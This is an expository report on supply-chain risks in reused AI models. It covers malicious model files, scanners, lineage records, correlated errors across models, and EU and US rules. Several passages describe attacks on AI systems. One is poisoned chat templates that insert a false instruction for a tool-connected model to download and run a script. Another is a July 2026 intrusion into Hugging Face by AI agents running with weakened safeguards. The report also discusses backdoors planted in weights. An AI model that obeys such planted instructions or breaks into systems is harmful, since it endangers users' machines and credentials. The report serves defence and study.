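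In the simplest patterns, the program passes the name directly to a loading command. In others, it first stores the name in a variable or passes it through a function the developer wrote. Some programs load the model only under a condition, such as when no saved copy exists. None of the patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin, or any step to make the file safe.

This finding fits the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, in which few downstream developers said they examine models directly. It is weaker than it sounds, though, because a search for frequent patterns cannot find rare ones. If one project in fifty compared hashes, that check might not reach the top 50. A company may also check models before its programmers get them, as DoorDash says it does, and its programs would then contain no trace of the check. Nguyen and colleagues accept that validation may not be entirely absent.

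They then counted the loading commands that could trigger the threat Protect AI had flagged in the model, and found 553. Of these, 533 involved pickle files: 272 used functions that offer no protection, and 261 left out or disabled an available protection. Commands that don't set the protection either way are hard to judge, because recent versions of PyTorch turn it on automatically, so whether the same line of code is dangerous could depend on the version installed.

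### What a scanner's warning means

Scanners flag files that could do something dangerous or that resemble such files. Several companies scan Hugging Face's models, each with different rules. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on the security company JFrog, code inside model weights is not always malicious, so JFrog's software also analyses what the code would do. JFrog warns that too many false alarms lead security teams to ignore real ones. JFrog sells a scanner and benefits from this argument, but examples of false alarms are easy to find.

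In a post on Hugging Face's forum, *This model has one file that has been marked as unsafe*, a beginner described following an official tutorial on fine-tuning DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The process seemed to work, but the hub then attached a warning to the finished model. The flagged file was `training_args.bin`, which records the training settings.

Security researchers also upload dangerous-looking models on purpose, to test the hub or to earn a reward for finding a weakness. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that many models flagged in an earlier scan seemed to come from a South Korean research network.

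The totals depend heavily on what counts as a warning. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. That is three times as many models as Nguyen and colleagues took from the company's database nine months later. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, the database rates models as safe, unsafe or suspicious, and anyone can dispute a rating. Nguyen and colleagues' list may therefore leave out models that were only suspicious, or whose ratings had changed.

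Scanners also miss some malicious models. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (February 2025) described two models whose pickle files could give an outsider control of the computer that loaded them. The scanner Hugging Face used passed both because the files were deliberately damaged and it did not examine them properly. The models appear to have been on the hub for more than eight months. ReversingLabs, the company that found them, thought they looked like a test of a new method. PyTorch's ordinary loading command could not open them, so few people are likely to have been harmed. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

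### Five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who writes for the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious chat templates and for data hidden at the end of GGUF files, where loading software never reads. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that the scan examined 572,184 templates without running any of them.

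All five models were advertised as "uncensored", meaning somebody had weakened or removed their refusals. The makers of the original models don't publish such versions, so a person who wants one has to trust an unknown uploader.

An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models, with a Windows program hidden at the end of each file. The program could steal passwords, record the screen and let an outsider control the computer. The templates were harmless until 26 November, when Mir2k replaced them with versions that made the model begin every answer with a command that, if run, would start the hidden program. A company that put such a model into a support assistant would notice quickly, because every customer would see the command.

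Three models from an account called timdedid worked less visibly. When the user's message contained a very common phrase, their template inserted a false instruction for the model to download and run a script. The attack works only if the user has connected the model to a tool that can run commands, as people do with coding assistants.

According to ThreatRoundup, loading one of these files does nothing to a computer by itself. Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag them. A developer who checked only for pickle files would have considered all five safe.

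### Why the two counts differ

Düzgün counted five models with working attacks, while the 16,977 on the Insights DB list include models that merely could run code. That explains much of the gap, but the two searches also covered different places. A malicious pickle file would not show up in a search of templates and GGUF files, and ThreatRoundup's remark about pickle scanners suggests that the five models could easily be missing from a list based on older threats. Five is therefore a minimum for the number of malicious models on the hub, but 16,977 cannot be treated as a maximum.

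The two counts also cover different periods. Insights DB had collected its warnings over a long period up to January 2026, whereas Düzgün saw only what was online on one day in November, so the five could not include any model that Hugging Face had already deleted. Neither count includes the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, probably the best-known malicious upload of the year, which appeared in May and was gone within days.

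### Downloads are not victims

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and masks personal information in text. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), by the security company HiddenLayer, reports that an imitation copied the original's model card almost word for word, adding only an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer later found six more repositories with nearly the same script under another account.

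The imitation reached first place on the hub's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers. Of the accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. In the news report *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face*, Fadilpašić nevertheless took the download count to mean that more than 240,000 computers had received the malware. Even a genuine download would have harmed only someone who then ran the script on Windows.

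Düzgün's title similarly turns 2,428 downloads of the five models into "2400+ victims", although the article explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Some of those downloads also date from before 26 November, and until then the Mir2k files contained the hidden program but nothing to start it. By 29 November the total had risen to 2,807 and Hugging Face had removed all five models, according to the Hong Kong journalist 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*.

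Legitimate use can also inflate download counts. A company that tests its software automatically may fetch the same model several times a day, so the 655,000 downloads of the lxyuan classifier could represent far fewer users. Download counts are still useful for comparing established models, but a sudden jump for an unknown model is little reason to choose it.

GitHub stars can also be faked. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign, discovered by JFrog, that lured Roblox players to malware in late November 2026. The attackers created 3,501 pages on Hugging Face Spaces and at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty. Their GitHub accounts gave one another about 340,000 stars, roughly 200 per repository. That would have met the 100-star minimum that Sens and colleagues used to choose projects for their count,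 but the repositories probably would not have met the study's minimum of 5,000 lines of code.

### Flaws in the Diffusers library

A fault in the loading software can make malicious files more dangerous, because a developer may believe that a safeguard is protecting her when it is not. Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound, had flaws of this kind. In *FaceHugger* (2026), Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran showed that a malicious repository could run its own code on a developer's computer even when she had not set `trust_remote_code`.

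The Diffusers library loaded a model in two steps. It first downloaded the repository and checked it for custom code, then read the downloaded files again and chose which code to run. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that the check was in the download step rather than where the library loads code. Any custom code that the first step missed and the second step found would run without permission.

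This could happen in several ways. The two steps used slightly different rules to recognise custom code, so one could miss a file that the other caught. The code could also come from a second repository, which the check ignored, or from a copy already on the computer, in which case the library skipped the check. Finally, the contents of a repository could change between two requests to the hub. Zaban and Shani measured this gap at about 0.3 seconds, so an attacker would need a popular repository and a lot of luck.

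The two researchers reported their findings on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face moved the check to the loading step in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April or 1 May, depending on the account, and the official notices followed in May. The three entries scored 8.8, 8.8 and 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Diffusers has about seven million downloads a month, though this figure again counts only downloads, and Zaban and Shani describe no attack that used the flaws. A product built before the fix remains exposed until its developers update the library, even if they never change the model.

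Pinning the model to one version would have prevented the attack that depended on timing, since both requests would then return the same files. Few of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied pinned versions. Zaban and Shani found a related problem in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that many language products use. A developer could approve a model's custom code and then receive a newer version a moment later. Transformers printed a warning but ran the new code.

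### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which could have given them access to models that thousands of products download. The attack ended on 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), and Hugging Face disclosed it three days later. The agents got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, then stole credentials for other internal systems. OpenAI later said that the agents were running on its models during an evaluation for which it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards.

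Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company found no evidence that anyone had altered public models, datasets or Spaces. It makes a stronger claim about the company's container images and published software packages, which it says were "verified clean". A developer who recorded a model file's hash before July can check independently whether the file has changed.

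## Theory and measurement of failures shared by many products

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had altered one popular model, many products could have acquired the same fault within days. Sharing a base model makes products more likely to be flawed at the same time, though it does not by itself make any single product more likely to be flawed. Using many base models helps less than one might expect, because language models from separate companies make many of the same mistakes. On one set of exam questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. Separate base models should protect much better against a backdoor that an attacker plants in one set of weights.

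### Fifty products and a 4 percent risk

Suppose that 50 companies each build a product on a pretrained model, that any such model has a 4 percent chance of containing a certain serious flaw, and that products always inherit the flaw from their model.

If every company uses a different base model and the flaws are independent, two of the 50 products will be flawed on average. The chance that at least one is flawed is $1 - 0.96^{50}$, or 87 percent. Ten or more flawed products would occur about once in 40,000 cases.

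If all 50 companies use the same base model, the average number of flawed products is still two, but there is a 96 percent chance that none is flawed and a 4 percent chance that all 50 are.

The variance measures this difference. If $X$ is the number of flawed products, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = n\,p(1-p)\,[1+(n-1)\rho],$$

where $n$ is the number of products, $p$ is the probability that any one of them is flawed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the flaws of any two products. The correlation is 0 if a flaw in one product says nothing about another, and 1 if both are always flawed or sound together. The term $n\,p(1-p)$ adds up the products' separate variances, and the rest comes from the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, each of which contributes $\rho\,p(1-p)$. With $\rho = 0$, the variance is $50 \times 0.04 \times 0.96 = 1.92$. With $\rho = 1$, it is 50 times as large, or 96.

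Real markets lie between these extremes. If the 50 companies divide evenly among five base models, the variance is 19.2. The chance that any products fail is then 18 percent, and usually ten would fail at once.

Fine-tuning can also remove flaws, as the experiments on bias and backdoors showed. Suppose all 50 products share a base model, but each has an even chance of losing the flaw during fine-tuning. The average number of flawed products falls to one and the correlation between products falls to 0.49, but there is still a 4 percent chance that about 25 products fail together.

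Products can also share the software around the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) traces 74 percent of user-reported failures in Llama models, 73 percent in Qwen and 58 percent in DeepSeek to the computing environment or the user's settings. Fifty products built on fifty different base models could therefore still fail together if they all used the same library and it had a bug.

### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

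*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a model of hiring to show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if the algorithm has no unusual flaw. Two firms each hire one person from the same candidates, whose true value they cannot see. Each firm can use its own staff's ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

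For example, three candidates might be worth 2, 1 and 0. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the Mallows model of noisy rankings, which divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. If that factor is 2 for the staff and 2.15 for the algorithm, the staff put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 59 percent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

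| The firm uses | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its staff | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| The algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, their average falls from 1.241 to 1.233. The second firm to hire must then take the next name on a list that its rival has already used. With its own ranking, it would have a new chance to notice a good candidate whom the algorithm had placed too low.

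Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the staff are, there is some more accurate algorithm that causes this loss, provided that two conditions hold:

- If two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list is worth more on average than the second name on that list.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

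If the algorithm is only as accurate as the staff, a firm whose rival uses it prefers its own staff, by the first condition. As the algorithm improves, that firm eventually becomes indifferent. At that point, the two firms' combined result when both use the algorithm is $U_H + U_{AH}$, where $U_H$ is the average value that the first firm to hire gets with its own staff, and $U_{AH}$ is what the second gets with its own staff after a rival that used the algorithm. If both relied on staff, the total would be $U_H + U_{HH}$, which is larger by the second condition. With a slightly better algorithm, both firms prefer to switch to it, but their total is still lower than if both had relied on staff.

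The conditions hold in several standard models of ranking, but not in the Plackett–Luce model, where sharing has no effect. The losses can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one example of about 4 percent, and another with three firms in which the average falls from 0.552 to 0.551. A much more accurate algorithm leaves everyone better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that sharing does not seem to pose a grave risk there.

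The argument also assumes competition for the same scarce thing, such as a candidate whom only one firm can hire. Two shops with support assistants can both give the correct answer about a refund, so this theorem is no reason for them to avoid the same base model. It matters more for recruiters, or for investors who want the same few companies.

### The same people rejected everywhere

Kleinberg and Raghavan measure the loss to firms. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied the people being judged. They propose that if decision-makers share training data or a base model, they will tend to fail the same individuals. To test this, they compare how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

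$$H = \frac{\Pr(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} \Pr(\text{system } i \text{ fails a person})}.$$

If two systems each fail 10 percent of people and their failures are independent, both would be expected to fail the same 1 percent of people. If both actually fail 3 percent, that is three times the expected rate, so $H$ is 3. The measure assumes that everyone deals with every system exactly once. In the experiments, a failure means a wrong classification, which is easier to establish than an unjust rejection.

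Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data usually raised $H$. They trained classifiers for different tasks, such as predicting whether people in US census data had a job or health insurance, using either the same people's records or different people's. Overall accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so a company that checked only its own error rate would not have noticed the rise in $H$.

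The results for shared base models were mixed. On celebrity portraits, one classifier looked for earrings and another for necklaces. Pairs that started from CLIP had less overlap in their failures than pairs trained from scratch, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect that the networks trained from scratch learned more of the portrait collection's peculiarities. Among the CLIP classifiers, keeping CLIP's features fixed gave more overlap than fine-tuning the whole model. The same was true of text classifiers built on RoBERTa, but a method that retrains only 0.08 percent of the weights gave about as little overlap as full fine-tuning. None of these experiments compared products built on one base model with products built on several, which is the choice in the example of the 50 companies.

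Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, dispute that sharing an algorithm excludes more people. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing may change who those ten are, but whether it is more likely to exclude a whole social group depends on the algorithms. If every available algorithm ranks some group last, sharing one is sure to exclude a group, while using a mixture may not. If no algorithm is that biased, sharing one can't exclude a whole group, but using a mixture still could, because a candidate can come second on every list and get no job.

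Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 language models rate real résumés against job descriptions and used the ratings to simulate hiring. In one simulation, 20 firms each interviewed their top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants independently and at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none, though some of them may have been poor candidates. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75 percent.

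In the second simulation, 30 firms each filled one job from a shared pool of 60 applicants. When all firms used the same model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because the favoured applicants had more offers to choose from. The firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though these models' errors were more alike than the errors of randomly chosen models.

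The critics' objection is therefore strongest where places are limited. A classifier that wrongly blocks posts containing "I am a Muslim" is not filling a limited number of places. If ten social networks built their filters on the same biased base model, all ten could block the same user's posts, and nobody else would gain a place.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues also measured agreement directly, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford. They counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, then used a regression to estimate how much this agreement rose with various characteristics the models shared.

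| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Language models compared | 349 | 71 |
| Same answer when both were wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33% |
| Increase if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Increase if both had the same architecture | 7.6 points | not estimated |
| Increase if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

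Models that share a developer or architecture agree more often, but models with neither in common still agree far more than they would by guessing at random. Models can also share an architecture without sharing a base model, as BERT and RoBERTa do. Common descent can raise agreement much further. A Llama model that handles images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An undisclosed common origin is one possible explanation.

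The most accurate models agree the most, so companies that each choose the best model available may end up with similar errors. *FinGREAT* (2026) reports a recent example from a test of 44 models on financial documents. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, from rival companies, each misclassified 35 of 483 passages and had 27 of those errors in common. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. Still, only two passages were misclassified by all 44 models, so a different model could often have corrected a mistake.

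Some of this agreement arises because certain questions are hard or have a tempting wrong answer. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed Kim and colleagues' data, which Garg had helped to collect, and adjusted for the difficulty of each question. Most of the unexplained agreement on HELM then disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

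That does not prove that the models are independent, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models miss a question because of a shared flaw, the question just looks hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 40 similar classifiers that predicted people's incomes. The classifiers seemed unrelated until the researchers added other kinds of model to the analysis, which revealed their shared errors. In the more varied Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that matched their makers, families and development methods more closely than their accuracy or the subjects they were good at. These clusters are better evidence that a shared origin leads to shared errors than the raw 42 percent is, though they do not isolate the effect of shared weights.

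Studies of open-ended estimates give similar results. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between different models' errors, or about 0.65 when extreme questions are given less weight. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), however, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models.

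The variance formula implies that averaging $n$ forecasts with correlation $\rho$ is as good as averaging $n/[1+(n-1)\rho]$ independent ones. At these correlations, ten copies of one model are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten different models to about 2.2. A company that uses a second language model to check the first gains something by choosing a different model, but much less than it would from an independent checker.

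None of these studies measured backdoors. Two unrelated base models may both fail on the same difficult sentence, but a trigger planted in one normally has no effect on the other. The exception would be if their makers had pretrained them on the same poisoned web text.

### One careful base model or many hasty ones

One argument for sharing a model is that 50 companies could pool the money they would have spent testing 50 separate models. If this cut the chance of a serious flaw from 4 percent to 1 percent, the average number of flawed products would fall from two to one half, but there would be a 1 percent chance that all 50 failed together.

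Whether a shared model is better than independent models depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If 50 shops' assistants each annoy some customers, the harm is roughly proportional to the number of flawed products, so a shared model with a lower risk of failure is better. If 50 hospitals lose the same diagnostic software on the same day, patients can't go to the next hospital. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, 50 independent models that each have a 4 percent risk of failure do as much expected harm as one shared model with a 0.24 percent risk. The shared model's risk would have to be about 17 times lower to match them.

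The pooled testing may also not happen, because each company may assume that the others have done it. Few of the developers whom Ajibode and colleagues surveyed examine a base model directly. A popular model is also a more attractive target for attackers, which may make it riskier than an obscure one, though its many users may find a flaw sooner. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when all the decisions come from one algorithm. But investigators need to know which products use the algorithm, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that companies often hide this.

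A single repair can reach every product only if each one adopts it. A team that has fine-tuned its own copy has to repeat the fine-tuning on the repaired weights, and projects rarely replace their models. Automatic updating is also risky, because a product that accepts every new version would accept a backdoored one just as quickly.

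## Tests of remedies, and the rules that assign responsibility

Developers can guard against inherited flaws at several points, but each precaution stops only some of them. File formats that store only weights keep a download from running hidden code, and a cryptographic signature reveals whether someone has altered a file. Neither removes flaws that the model learned or that someone planted in it. Tests of the finished product can find biases and a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests. Developers also need reliable records of a model's origin to learn that its base model has turned out to be faulty, but existing records are poor. Among 908,449 Hugging Face models with a recorded parent or child, half had a missing, unknown or inconsistent licence. EU law now requires makers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them, but it exempts many open-source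 models. In the United States, an order published in October 2026 bans one Chinese company's models from civilian federal agencies.

### File formats that cannot run code

Hugging Face developed the Safetensors format as a replacement for pickle. A Safetensors file has a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights. The loading program copies the numbers into memory, and the file contains no instructions for it to carry out. In 2023 the security company Trail of Bits audited the software for Hugging Face and two other organisations and found no flaw that would let a file run code.

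Converting a pickle file to Safetensors removes any malicious instructions but copies the weights exactly, so a trained backdoor still works just as well. Converting the file also requires opening it, preferably on an isolated computer that holds no passwords. The format doesn't stop attacks from elsewhere in the repository, such as a malicious chat template.

In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Christou and colleagues (2025) reported that 44.9 percent of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle. They built a safer loader for these models that analyses the source code of a machine-learning library, works out which functions a harmless file would need, and blocks all others. The loader rejected every malicious file in their collection and opened 79.8 percent of the harmless ones. Developers whose harmless files fail to open would be tempted to switch the protection off.

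### What scanners miss

Most scanners search pickle files for functions known to be dangerous, so an attacker can look for a dangerous function that is not on the list. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) describes a systematic search for such functions. The researchers found 133 usable ones, nearly all of which got past the scanners they tested, and even the best scanner missed 89 percent. They also identified 22 ways that five machine-learning frameworks load pickle files, 19 of which the scanners overlooked entirely.

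The researchers were looking for functions that scanners would miss, and many real attackers make less effort to avoid detection, so these figures do not mean that scanners miss 89 percent of the malicious files on a hub. But anyone can repeat the search and test a file against the public scanners before uploading it.

False alarms are a problem even for an accurate scanner because malicious models are rare. A scanner that wrongly flags one harmless repository in 1,000 would raise about 3,270 false alarms on a hub with 3.27 million repositories. Even if the hub had 500 malicious repositories, a hundred times as many as Düzgün found, and the scanner caught them all, 87 percent of its warnings would be false.

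File scanners also don't look for backdoors in the weights. Programs that do, such as Neural Cleanse, missed some of the newer backdoors in tests run by the attacks' inventors.

### Signatures

To sign a model, its maker computes a hash of every file and uses a secret key to produce a signature for the list of hashes. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one weight has changed. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models. It can tie a signature to an existing account, such as an email address, and record it in a public log, so that makers don't have to guard a secret key for years.

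After the July break-in at Hugging Face, a signature would have let any developer check a model, even without an earlier record of its hash, if the model's maker had not kept the secret key on Hugging Face's servers.

A valid signature proves that a particular person or company published exactly these files, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. If 250 poisoned documents got into a company's pretraining text, the company would sign the resulting weights without knowing about the backdoor, and every copy of the model would pass the check. An attacker can sign a model too. The imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter came from an account called Open-OSS, and a signature from that account would have been valid, so it would have protected only users who knew to expect OpenAI's signature.

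Fine-tuning, merging and quantization all produce new files, which the original maker's signature does not cover. Whoever made the new model can sign it and state which base model it came from, but the signature proves only who made that statement.

In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) sort defences by the stage at which a flaw enters. They list signed files and isolated loading under packaging, where an attacker might tamper with weights, and backdoor detection under pretraining. Their survey does not measure how well these defences work. The sorting does show why signing cannot replace a search for backdoors, because signing protects a model only from changes made afterwards.

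### Bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists a product's models, datasets and software. A company can use it to find which products to examine when someone reports a flaw, though it doesn't prevent flaws. With this list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi K2.5 from the start.

SPDX 3.0, a standard format for these lists, has a section for AI models, and some tools can fill it in automatically. But a tool can copy only what the model's maker has recorded. Ajibode and colleagues therefore think the main obstacle is collecting information about the base models, not generating the list. One downstream developer in their survey complained that most tools produce "hallucinated or incomplete data" because they cannot inspect a model's internals. Another said a tool crashed on unusual data types.

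### How reliable lineage records are

In *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how well information passes from parent models to the models derived from them on Hugging Face. They checked the licences of 908,449 models with a declared link to another model against eight automated rules, and about 55 percent broke at least one. The most common problem, affecting 459,745 models, was a licence that was missing, unknown or in conflict with other information about the model. In 13 percent of models, restrictive terms from an earlier model had disappeared, for example when somebody relabelled a model based on Llama 3 as Apache 2.0.

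| How the child was made | Parents without a licence | Children without a licence | Links where a permissive licence replaced a restrictive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.5% | 56.7% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 10.2% | 25.9% | 8.05% |
| Merging | 35.9% | 62.5% | 3.0% |
| Quantization | 22.0% | 29.7% | 4.1% |

Adapter makers may leave the licence field empty because they assume the parent model's licence applies. Han and colleagues suspect that people who have spent money and used private data to fine-tune a model regard the result as their own, and so replace the licence.

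Licences are a test of record-keeping. A licence takes one line to copy, so if so many makers fail to carry it over from a parent model to the models built from it, they are unlikely to pass on a warning about a bias or a backdoor more reliably. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 23 percent of downstream developers put licence violations among their top three risks, more than chose hidden bias.

The records are probably worse than the data suggest, because the 908,449 models would not include one whose developer conceals its parent and which has no declared children. Even complete records can be hard to read. One merged Llama model lists three parents but has 19 ancestors, one of which has a licence that forbids commercial use. However, Han and colleagues' rules only detect possible conflicts and cannot settle whether a licence was broken.

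In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed the chain into finished software, linking 12,180 GitHub projects to 3,988 language models and 708 datasets. About 35 percent of these items had no licence, and 52 percent of the chains contained at least one licence conflict. Some of these conflicts are minor, such as different patent terms in two permissive licences, so the figure does not mean that half of the projects are in legal trouble.

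Software can find some of these conflicts. Researchers built a tool for this that uses a language model, and it scored 88 percent on ordinary software licences and 89 percent on licences written for AI. The best existing tool scored 76 and 81 percent. The measure, F1, penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. The researchers reported 60 of the conflicts their tool found to the projects concerned, and developers had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time the paper appeared.

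### Finding a parent from the weights

When a model card omits the base model, the weights may still give it away. Suppose two teams have each trained a LoRA adapter of thickness 8 on the same layer $W$ and merged it in. The results are

$$W_1 = W + sB_1A_1, \qquad W_2 = W + sB_2A_2.$$

The difference $W_1 - W$ has rank at most 8, so its 2,880 rows are all combinations of eight rows. The difference $W_1 - W_2$ has rank at most 16. Two layers of this size from separately trained models would normally differ by a matrix of full rank, 2,880, so the low rank clearly shows that the models are related. Full fine-tuning and quantization remove this pattern because they change weights everywhere, but the changes are usually small, and a child model's weights remain much closer to its parent's than to those of an unrelated model.

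Distance alone doesn't show which of two models came first. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2025), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that the number of extreme weights changes steadily during training, which gives a clue to the order. They then searched for the family tree that connects all the models with the smallest total distance. This approach does not suit merged models, which have more than one parent, because a tree allows each model only one. It also needs the true parent to be among the models compared.

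An investigator who cannot see a product's weights can still compare its answers with those of other models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model is derived from another, based on whether the two agree more often than unrelated models do. On more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the derived models, and 90 to 95 percent of the models it identified as derived really were. The largest model had 4 billion weights, far fewer than many commercial models. A method like this could help explain why the Google and Writer models made nearly identical mistakes.

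Distillation is the hardest case. Han and colleagues leave it out of their system and describe finding such links as an open research question.

### Testing the base model and the finished product

File checks and lineage records cannot show whether a support assistant insults customers. Somebody has to test the assistant itself, not only the base model, because fine-tuning can weaken refusals, quantization can change the model again, and a filter in the surrounding software may block an answer that the model alone would give.

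Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend safety regression tests, which repeat the same tests after every change. The shop could put the same few hundred questions to gpt-oss-20b as downloaded, to the fine-tuned version and to the complete assistant. If all three fail, the flaw came with the base model, and other products built on it may have it too. If only the later versions fail, the shop introduced the flaw.

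The number of tests limits what a good result can prove. If a flaw appears in a share $p$ of relevant inputs, $n$ tests miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. This probability falls to 5 percent when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 330 harmful requests with no failures, the shop can be fairly confident that its assistant fails on less than about 1 percent of similar requests. The test does not show how the assistant handles other kinds of request, or whether it has a backdoor.

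Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that some leaks have nothing to do with the base model. If a shop's AI assistant can look up orders and the shop has set the permissions carelessly, a customer may obtain someone else's address even though the model is safe by itself. Only a test of the whole product would find this leak.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ calculations and it can produce text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The ImageNet networks behind the steel defect detector fall far outside this definition, so the detector's builders can claim nothing from the networks' makers under these rules.

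Under Article 53 of the Act, the provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. The minimum information listed in Annex XII includes the model's intended tasks, architecture and licence, and the type and origin of its training data. It does not include the results of tests for bias or backdoors, although a known bias seems to be a limitation that the provider must disclose.

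The documentation duty does not apply to models under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it forbids commercial use or makes large users negotiate separate terms. Some newer Chinese licences described by the House Homeland Security Committee require such negotiation, so developers of models under those licences may owe European customers more documentation than developers of freely licensed models do.

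Under the guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider too if the modification takes more than one third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the limit is one third of $10^{25}$ calculations for a model with systemic risk and one third of the general threshold for other models. Training gpt-oss-20b took a little over 210,000 hours on H100 processors, so the shop would pass the limit at about 70,000 hours. The tutorial's fine-tuning took 18 minutes. Modifiers who pass the limit have to document only their own changes.

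Most downstream teams never become model providers, but they are still responsible for the products they sell. A shop that uses a chatbot has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that sells hiring software will have to examine its data for bias and show that the software is accurate, wherever the base model came from. If the base model's maker is exempt from the documentation duty, the company will have to get the information it needs through its own testing.

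The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build on a model can file a complaint against its provider. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

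### DeepSeek in American federal agencies

The United States has no comparable duty on model makers. Its most direct rule on reused models is Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01, in which the Department of Homeland Security told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Private businesses may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

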